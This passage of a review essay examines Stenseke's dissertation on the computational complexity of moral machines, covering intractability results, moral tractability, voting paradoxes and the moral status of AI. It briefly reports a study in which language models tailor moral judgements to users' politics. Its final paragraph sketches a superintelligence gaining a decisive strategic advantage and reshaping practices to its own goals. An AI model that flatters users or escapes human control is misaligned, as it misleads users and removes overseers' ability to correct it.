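A real machine has no oracle and must predict the consequences itself. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each variable has a probability that depends on its direct causes. Stenseke's example is a version of the trolley problem with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether a trolley has run away and whether someone pulls the lever. A consequentialist might want to know how likely the trolley is to hit five people, given that it is a holiday.

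If the variables form a simple chain, with each one affecting only the next, a computer can work out the probability in about nv² steps, where n is the number of variables and v is the number of values each can take. For networks in general, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard, because a network can represent a logical formula, so calculating the probability can show whether the formula can be true. Deciding whether a formula can be true was the first problem anyone proved to be NP-complete. Approximating the probability within a guaranteed margin is also NP-hard.

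Planning a sequence of actions is PSPACE-complete in several standard forms, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. A world described by n yes-or-no facts can be in 2ⁿ states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through very many of them. The planner needs little memory because it can track one state at a time, but it may need a very long time.

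The robot may also be unable to observe what matters most, such as whether the resident is in pain or only confused. It then has to base its decision on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps and undecidable when there is no limit. Decisions are also hard to compute when the world changes by itself. In Stenseke's example, a kindergarten has fewer babysitters than children, and unwatched children continue to get into mischief. Deciding whom to watch is an instance of the "restless bandit" problem, which is PSPACE-hard even to approximate.

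### Why simple rules are not simple

These results seem to favour deontology, because a machine can follow a stored rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" in a single step. Stenseke points out that this only works if the machine can recognise X and Y is always the right response to X. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions. A robot in a classroom could harm a child in countless ways, and most of the difficulty is in recognising them. Simple-looking human laws also rely on citizens to understand them and on courts to interpret them in difficult cases.

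The amount of computation needed to follow the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, depends on how the rule is interpreted. If an agent only considers whether it would accept an action itself, it compares every action with each of its own preferences. With 10 actions and 20 preferences, this takes 200 checks. But a judge who followed this version could never send anyone to prison. If the agent considers the preferences of 30 other people instead, it needs 6,000 checks, which is still tractable, but it now has to know what all those people want. A third version applies to the agent's behaviour in general, including how it applies the Golden Rule. Stenseke finds no way to count the steps this version requires without a computational description of an adult human being.

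An agent might also look for rules that benefit everyone if everyone follows them. Game theorists study a related idea, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has at least one, but finding it may be hard. For two players, the task is complete for the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a generally fast way to find it. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, because the agent has to compare equilibria as well as find one.

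Coordination through a shared signal is easier to compute. Drivers who obey traffic lights are in a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by ignoring the signal. A computer can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time, but finding the one that is best for everyone is again NP-hard in nearly all the classes of compactly described games studied so far.

Less computing power can help people cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, perfectly rational players who know the number of rounds betray each other from the start, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds. Stenseke takes this to suggest that moral rules may work best as shortcuts for agents with limited minds, but such agents cannot verify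 whether a different rule would have been better.

Other machines use formal logic to work out what their rules imply. Deciding whether a formula in basic propositional logic can be true is NP-complete, and the number of ways to assign "true" and "false" doubles with every variable. Many logics of obligation build on modal logic, which adds necessity and possibility. A computer may then have to consider many possible worlds, and checking whether a formula holds in all of them is PSPACE-complete in most standard systems. It becomes EXPTIME-complete if the logic can also express common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Some logics of obligation are tractable, but Stenseke's example achieves this by severely restricting what its formulas can express.

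Whether deontology takes less computation than consequentialism depends on the task. Reynolds had found no difference between them, but Felix Lindner and colleagues found in 2020 that a machine can check a plan against deontological principles in linear time, whereas the utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete. In the linear-time check, somebody has already decided which actions are wrong, and the machine only has to look for them in the plan. If it also has to work out which rules are justified, it faces many of the same problems as a consequentialist machine.

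### An experiment with three algorithms

Rules can also store the results of earlier calculations. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much time this saves. They created simulated environments with ten situations, each offering several actions with fixed consequences. Each consequence had a random whole-number value between −40 and +40, which an agent could discover only by performing the action. They ran three algorithms for 300 decisions each and counted the steps each decision took.

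The first algorithm tries every action in a situation, then compares all the known values each time the situation recurs and chooses the best. The second accepts any action with a positive value. The third also tries every action, but then saves a rule to perform the best one whenever the situation recurs. All three came close to their final average after about 100 decisions. The second was much faster than the first but found only satisfactory actions. The third found the best actions, as the first did, with a twentieth of the computation.

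Rules do save computation here, but the environment is unusually favourable to them. The same ten situations recur in exactly the same form, with the same consequences, so an answer that was right once is always right. The amount saved also depends on how many actions the first algorithm has to compare each time. To find the best action, both exploring algorithms also have to try the worst one, which nobody would accept from a surgical robot. Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that real environments are far more complex, and that the computation needed to make a decision may be trivial compared with that needed to train the system beforehand.

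### Learning from examples

An artificial virtuous agent also does most of its computation during training. Once trained, it can respond quickly, so the main concern is how many examples it needs to learn from. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method is better than any other if every possible world is equally likely. Stenseke illustrates this with a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. Of the eight possible sequences, any method predicts one perfectly, makes one mistake in three, makes two mistakes in another three, and gets one entirely wrong, so on average it is wrong half the time. The same would be true of a machine that learned to label acts as courageous, if every way of labelling them were equally likely.

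Learning therefore requires assumptions about which patterns are plausible. Under the model of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner chooses from a limited set of possible rules. If one of them is correct, the learner needs at most about

(1/ε) × ln(H/δ)

examples, where H is the number of possible rules, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. With 1,000 possible rules, an error rate of 10 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, this makes 100 examples. With a million possible rules, it makes only 169. Having enough examples does not guarantee that the learner can find a good rule quickly, however, and for several kinds of rule this search is NP-hard.

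Stenseke concedes that such results have limited relevance to machine learning in practice. They do not explain why large neural networks, including language models, perform so well on cases they have not seen, and computer scientists had no rigorous explanation when the paper appeared. Stenseke concludes that the main difficulty for moral learning is justifying the assumptions that make it work. This seems right, because someone has to decide which acts count as similar before a machine can generalise from one to another, and that decision is partly moral.

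### Whether perfect moral machines are impossible

Stenseke firmly concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible and that developers should aim to make the best use of limited resources. Others had reached similar conclusions less formally, and Stenseke expects that these conclusions won't surprise researchers who study the limits of human rationality.

"Impossible" covers several cases here. For undecidable problems, no algorithm exists. EXPTIME-complete problems have algorithms, but computer scientists have proved that none runs in polynomial time. The results about NP-hard and PSPACE-complete problems depend on unproved assumptions, although PSPACE-complete problems might remain intractable even if P equals NP. The argument also requires the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no future computer will be more than polynomially faster than the standard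 model of a computer. The paper states that this thesis must be false for the conclusion to follow, which is evidently a slip.

A critic may object that a problem can be NP-hard even if only a few of its instances are difficult. Stenseke answers that an algorithm must handle every possible input, including the worst. That is a fair requirement for a perfect machine, but worst-case difficulty is weak evidence of how often an ordinary care robot would face a hard instance. Stenseke also accepts that polynomial time is not a definitive boundary between feasible and infeasible problems.

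Many moral decisions also involve only a few possible actions. With four, 15 or 64 checks are no obstacle, and Stenseke agrees that intractability is not a major concern if the input is certain to remain small. But the example leaves out most of what makes real decisions difficult. It assumes that an oracle is available, that the world does not change while the machine calculates, and that the machine can perform each action only once.

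Larger problems may have a structure that makes them easier. Bayesian networks are tractable if they are close enough to a chain or a tree, and some NP-hard problems take time that grows exponentially only with one part of the input, which may be small in practice. Stenseke replies that nothing guarantees that reality has this structure. A machine that assumes a simple network may calculate quickly and correctly from a false picture of what causes what. This is a serious risk, but engineers can investigate it for a particular job, so it doesn't rule out good machines in general.

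Another option is to approximate, because many problems that are intractable to solve exactly have fast algorithms that guarantee an answer within a known distance of the best one. Stenseke objects that someone must then justify accepting that gap. If the best plan has a moral value of 100 and the machine guarantees only 50, the difference might be somebody's life. Some of the problems, such as inference in Bayesian networks, are also NP-hard to approximate.

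Many moral philosophers would say that morality requires only a permissible action, not the best one, and that several actions are usually permissible. Stenseke replies that this brings back the problem of justifying a threshold, and leaves it to others to analyse permissibility in particular contexts. This reply is weaker than the rest, because justifying a threshold is a task for moral philosophy and doesn't lengthen the machine's calculation. If half of all plans are permissible, a robot that can recognise a permissible plan will find one after two random attempts on average, whether it has four possible actions or sixty. If only one plan in a billion is permissible, finding one may be as hard as finding the best. The complexity of acting permissibly therefore depends on how demanding morality is, which complexity theory cannot determine.

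## What a moral theory can ask of people and machines

### The moral tractability thesis

People have limited time and memory too, so the complexity results may apply to them as well as to machines. Stenseke proposes the moral tractability thesis, that computational tractability constrains moral behaviour, moral problem-solving and moral cognition, given some reasonable model of human moral cognition. Nobody knows what kind of computer the brain is, or whether any model of computation describes it well. Stenseke relies on the weaker observation that no human mind seems able to solve problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

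The thesis extends an older one from cognitive science, the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that human cognitive capacities must be tractable because minds and brains are finite. The usual version sets the limit at polynomial time. In the dissertation *Tractable cognition* (online 2017), the psychologist Iris van Rooij calls this the dominant view and proposes a looser limit, fixed-parameter tractability. Van Rooij also argues for the looser limit in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), because polynomial time may be too restrictive.

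A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in about f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and k measures one feature of the input. The function f may grow exponentially, so the problem is manageable only while k is small. Suppose the staff of a nursing home want to keep quarrelling residents apart at dinner by serving at most five of the 100 residents in their rooms. There are about 75 million groups of five to check. But at least one member of every quarrelling pair has to leave the dining room, so the staff can pick any pair and consider two cases, one where the first member leaves and one where the second does. In each case they pick another pair that is still together, and so on. After five rounds they have at most 2⁵ = 32 cases, whether the home has 100 residents or 1,000. If twenty residents could eat in their rooms, there would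 be up to about a million cases.

Stenseke's formal version of the moral tractability thesis uses this looser limit, so people may be able to solve some moral problems that are NP-hard in general, as long as the part that causes the difficulty stays small.

### From "ought implies can" to easier theories

Stenseke derives a standard for moral theories from the thesis. Insofar as a theory is meant to guide action, the problems an agent must solve to follow it should be tractable with the agent's resources. If they are not, the theory is unrealistically demanding, and philosophers should revise it.

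The argument rests on the principle that "ought implies can". In the dissertation, Stenseke applies the principle to the actions a robot can perform, so nobody should give a robot with arms but no legs a task that involves walking. Extended to computation, the principle implies that an agent who cannot work out which action is best has no duty to perform it. But "can" has two meanings here. Someone who does not know the combination to a safe can physically turn the dial to the right numbers, but cannot open the safe on purpose. An intractable theory fails only if "ought" implies the second kind of ability, and philosophers who think that people sometimes have duties they cannot identify will reject that premise.

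Many consequentialists also reply that their theory defines which act is right and was never meant as a procedure for deciding. A doctor can accept that the best treatment is the one with the best outcome and still follow the hospital's guidelines. Stenseke allows for this by limiting the standard to theories meant to guide action, so a theory that only defines rightness does not have to meet it. But such a theory gives an engineer no procedure to program, so the engineer needs a second theory about how to decide.

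In a similar debate about shortcuts, many psychologists respond to an intractable theory of some mental capacity by suggesting that people use heuristics, or rules of thumb. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reject this response and recommend revising the theory. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, also deny that psychologists can avoid the problem by saying that people only behave as if they did the calculation. Stenseke's demand on moral theories resembles theirs, except that a moral theory can be true even if everyone falls short of it, while a psychological theory is false if people do not do what it describes.

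An intractable ideal can also be useful for comparing shortcuts. In *Bounded Morality* (2026), Kanwal, Tran and Mineault define "moral regret" as the expected loss from using a limited strategy instead of the one an agent with unlimited resources would use. In BridgeWorld, for example, about ten agents a day drown if they always attempt a rescue and about 7.5 if they have the best level of courage, so the regret of always attempting a rescue is about 2.5 deaths a day. Nobody can calculate the ideal for larger problems, but researchers could measure a strategy's regret on small ones and check whether it rises as the problems get larger.

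Kanwal and colleagues also separate two sources of difficulty. Breadth is the number of people or groups an agent considers, plus the number of influences between them. Depth is the number of steps ahead the agent looks. The work of evaluating one plan is proportional to breadth times depth. A care robot that considers three people and three influences between them has a breadth of 6, so looking four steps ahead takes 24 units of work. Adding a fourth person, with one influence between that person and each of the others, raises the breadth to 10, and the same 24 units are then enough for only two steps. On this account, two people with the same values may disagree because one considers more people and the other looks further ahead.

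Stenseke hopes for a "resource-rational" moral theory, which would guide agents to the best results that their limited resources allow. Such a theory would meet the standard by design, but finding it may be harder than solving the original moral problem. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) discusses a similar difficulty in psychology. Proponents of resource-rationality there rely on evolution to produce a mind that works within its limits, but engineers have to design such a machine themselves.

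Stenseke also suggests using the thesis to judge responsibility. Someone who acts badly may deserve blame if the problem was within their means, but if it was beyond them, they failed for lack of competence. But a nurse with thirty seconds to act may be able to solve an intractable problem with four options and not a tractable one with a thousand. To decide whether the nurse deserves blame, we would need to know how long the decision takes a competent person, and whether the nurse could have prepared for it.

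### What would test the thesis

Researchers could vary the two parts of the dining-room task separately, first raising the number of residents while keeping the number who may eat in their rooms at three, then raising the number who may eat in their rooms while keeping the number of residents fixed. If people use something like the procedure above, the second change should slow them down much more than the first. If people reliably solved large versions of a moral problem that remains intractable no matter which part is kept small, that would be evidence against the thesis.

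A defender can respond to almost any result by choosing another parameter or another "reasonable model" of what people are computing, so researchers would have to specify both before the experiment. They would also have to rule out simpler explanations for people's mistakes, since people also make mistakes in long multiplication, which is tractable.

Evidence about cognition in general is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on how people form categories, understand language and reason about one another. In several cases the polynomial-time limit fails and the fixed-parameter version holds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks that people seem to find harder are not the computationally harder ones. This case matters most for ethics because many moral decisions depend on what other people think and want.

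Stenseke offers the moral version as a hypothesis for future experiments and reports no experiments that test it. The closest evidence comes from psychological studies cited by Kanwal and colleagues, in which time pressure and mental load impair deliberate moral reasoning but not quick judgements. These studies support the idea that moral thinking uses up limited resources, but they do not show that its limits match the boundary between tractable and intractable problems.

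### What people bring to a theory

Even a tractable theory may be of little use to an agent that cannot apply it sensibly. Stenseke (2022), in *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines*, a conference paper that the dissertation lists under 2023, argues that people benefit from normative theories only because they already have four kinds of capacity, which machines lack:

- **Higher-order rationality.** People can adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They can also interpret others as having beliefs and desires, and imagine moral alternatives.
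- **Autonomy.** They act intentionally, with understanding and free from controlling influence.
- **Normative flexibility.** They can take different kinds of moral consideration into account, such as both duties and outcomes.
- **Theory-specific cognition.** They have the abilities a given theory relies on, such as causal reasoning for consequentialism, logic for deontology and learning for virtue ethics.

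In the dissertation, Stenseke invents a robot called KantBot that never lies. It immediately saves a drowning child, but it also spoils every surprise party. A person who believed in honesty would notice that something had gone wrong and reconsider the rule or its scope. KantBot cannot reconsider the rule, so a person's reasons for adopting it are not reasons to program it into KantBot.

Language models have since weakened parts of this argument. Stenseke cites studies in which they passed tests of understanding what other people believe and reproduced human moral judgements with near-perfect accuracy. In 2024 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that one model gave more trustworthy and thoughtful moral advice than an expert ethicist. It is no longer plausible that machines in general cannot reason logically or consider both duties and outcomes. In a 2026 opinion piece, Stenseke expects AI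 to surpass most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim about the foreseeable future.

The other capacities are harder to assess from such studies. Reproducing people's judgements shows that a model can predict them, but not that it can revise a principle in response to a counterexample. Another study that Stenseke cites found that models tailor their moral judgements to a user's political identity, which could be normative flexibility or telling users what they want to hear. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested consistency more directly in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025). Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so the advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. An agent in reflective equilibrium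 would not accept both answers. Newer models may do better on the same test.

Imitating human judgement may also be the wrong goal. Kanwal and colleagues argue that a system which does so risks copying the limits of human thinking. They argue that developers should aim for moral reasoning that improves as a system's capacity grows.

People may fail the 2022 paper's test as well. Stenseke acknowledges this in the dissertation, citing Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgements are mostly gut reactions which people justify afterwards, and experiments showing that people have little access to the causes of their own choices. If few people reach reflective equilibrium, failing to reach it cannot by itself disqualify machines. Stenseke could answer that people only need enough of each capacity to notice when a theory misleads them. The difference between people and machines would then be one of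 degree, which engineers can reduce.

### Starting from the practice

Stenseke instead proposes starting with a human practice and asking what a machine would need to take part in it. Stenseke says the case for this approach would hold even if machines were rational, autonomous and conscious.

Developers who start from a moral theory to build a self-driving car have to interpret the theory, turn it into a way of making decisions, turn that into an algorithm, and fit the algorithm to real roads. A utilitarian team, for instance, must decide whether utility means pleasure or satisfied preferences, whose utility counts, and how far ahead the car should calculate consequences. If each of the four steps allowed only three defensible choices, the team could build 81 different utilitarian cars.

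Developers who start from the practice of driving first ask why anyone should let a machine drive. Suppose the answer is that it would cause fewer collisions. The developers then study what driving involves. The car can brake, steer, accelerate and signal, often with less than a second to decide. It also has to follow traffic law and the unwritten rules that a good chauffeur knows, such as when to let another driver merge. The developers then work out which abilities the car needs, such as recognising that a pedestrian is about to cross. If no existing method provides those abilities well enough to reduce collisions, they should look for another solution, which may not be a machine.

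Stenseke thinks that this approach also makes disagreement more manageable. People can argue forever about what is good in itself, but at a crossing the car either brakes or doesn't. Even so, practical disagreements can be impossible to settle neatly. Suppose the car can drive slowly down a street, drive at normal speed or take a detour, and three equal groups of residents rank the options as follows:

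| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Slow | Normal | Detour |
| Commuters | Normal | Detour | Slow |
| Shopkeepers | Detour | Slow | Normal |

Two of the three groups prefer slow to normal, two prefer normal to a detour, and two prefer a detour to slow, so every option loses to another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a complete ranking while meeting three reasonable conditions. The result must rank A above B if everyone does, no single voter may dictate it, and the order of A and B must not depend on what people think of C. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied such theorems to the training of language models on people's rankings of the models' answers, and concluded that no democratic version of this method can align a model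 with everyone.

Stenseke accepts these results but points out that the flaws of every voting system are no reason to give up voting. Stenseke's 2025 chapter *Optipolitis* takes up the related question of whether politics is an optimisation problem. Arrow's theorem is one reason to doubt it, since an optimiser needs a single measure of what is better and a divided public may not provide one.

A more serious objection to the practice-first approach is that practices can be bad. In a city where drivers rarely stop for pedestrians, a self-driving car that learned the local etiquette would not stop either. Developers need a standard from outside the practice to conclude that the car should stop, and moral theories exist partly to provide one. Stenseke wants to keep normative ethics but ground it in the practices it serves, and the first step of his approach already requires a judgement that the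 machine is justified. The approach is also harder to apply to a language model that gives medical, legal and personal advice, because it is used in many practices with different norms.

### The change between the papers

In a footnote to the dissertation, Stenseke reports that a commentator on a draft noticed "something of a plot twist" between the first three papers, which are more optimistic about building moral machines, and the last four, which are more sceptical. Stenseke agrees that some points in the later papers, particularly those on normative theories and moral agency, could be used to criticise the earlier ones, and asks readers to consider the overall contribution rather than the inconsistencies.

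This criticism applies most clearly to the artificial virtuous agents. Their design ties a machine's virtues to its job, so developers could adapt it to a practice, but BridgeWorld did not start from one. Stenseke took honesty, courage and generosity from virtue ethics and built a world in which they would matter. BridgeWorld's agents have only one of the capacities on the later list, a simple form of learning.

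"Earlier" and "later" refer mainly to the order of the papers in the dissertation. The BridgeWorld experiment, the critique of normative theories and the essay on *Klara and the Sun* all appeared in 2022, so Stenseke was developing his optimistic work and his sceptical work at about the same time.

### Moral agency from within and from outside

Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, is an artificial companion to a girl. Stenseke uses the novel to compare two ways of deciding whether such a being is a moral agent and whether it has moral status, meaning that others owe it consideration for its own sake. Infants, for example, have moral status but are not moral agents. The "view from within" starts from Klara's perspective and what it is like to be her, while the "view from outside" starts from how other people judge her.

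Stenseke concludes that the people around Klara ultimately determine her moral standing, whatever she is like inside. They also judge her by more than her behaviour. Josie's mother is attached to the idea that there is something special inside a person, while the roboticist Capaldi thinks the right functions are enough, so the two could watch Klara do the same thing and disagree about what she is.

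This convincingly describes how people would treat Klara, but if it also determined how they ought to treat her, it would justify slaveholders' refusal to recognise the people they enslaved, which was wrong. Stenseke uses the example of slavery in the later manuscript, *Knowing and Owing Each-Other*, to show what is missing from theories based on practices alone. Theories based on capacities alone have a different problem, because they depend on disputed and perhaps unanswerable questions about consciousness and free will.

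The manuscript describes a single process in which capacities and practices shape each other over evolutionary and cultural history, during a person's upbringing and in everyday encounters. For example, parents begin to blame a child for breaking promises, the child learns to feel guilty and plan ahead, and the parents then expect more. Stenseke argues that interactions between people and machines are not yet stable or regular enough to produce norms of this kind. They might eventually do so, or lead to new kinds of relationship that people should not measure against human ones.

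The theory explains why capacities and practices usually match among adult humans, but its implications are less clear when the two conflict. Slaveholding societies should have changed their practice to reflect the capacities of the people they enslaved. If millions of people came to treat an unconscious chatbot as a friend who owes them loyalty, it seems they should change their practice too. If practices should change whenever they conflict with capacities, the theory is closer to the capacity view than it first appears.

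### Conscious machines and superintelligence

Stenseke admits to having been "consistently inconsistent" about whether machines could have the rationality, autonomy and consciousness of a full moral agent, but is inclined to think they could in principle, because these capacities emerged in humans through natural processes, without any non-physical ingredient. This reasoning supports the view that some artificial system could have them, but it does not show that a digital computer could, since consciousness might depend on features of living bodies that a program lacks. Stenseke does not claim that building such a machine would be easy or that current AI research is heading towards it.

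Misjudging whether machines are conscious could be a serious mistake. People could admit machines that feel nothing to the moral community, or they could fail to recognize conscious machines and might then cause suffering on an enormous scale. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. In 2025, Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed a more moderate policy, under which researchers would proceed gradually, follow strict safety protocols and be honest about what they do not know. Stenseke does not choose between these proposals, but he holds that ethical deliberation on the scale of the debate about human cloning must come before any attempt to make a conscious, autonomous and rational machine.

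Stenseke calls the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, central to AI ethics but says that the dissertation largely avoids them. It briefly argues that such a system's superior cognitive abilities would plausibly give it a decisive strategic advantage over humans, and that its goals might conflict with human lives. Leaving out these risks limits how far the practice-first approach applies. Developers can fit a car to the practice of driving because people decide where the car goes and can take it off the road, but a system with a decisive advantage over people could change the practice to suit its own goals.
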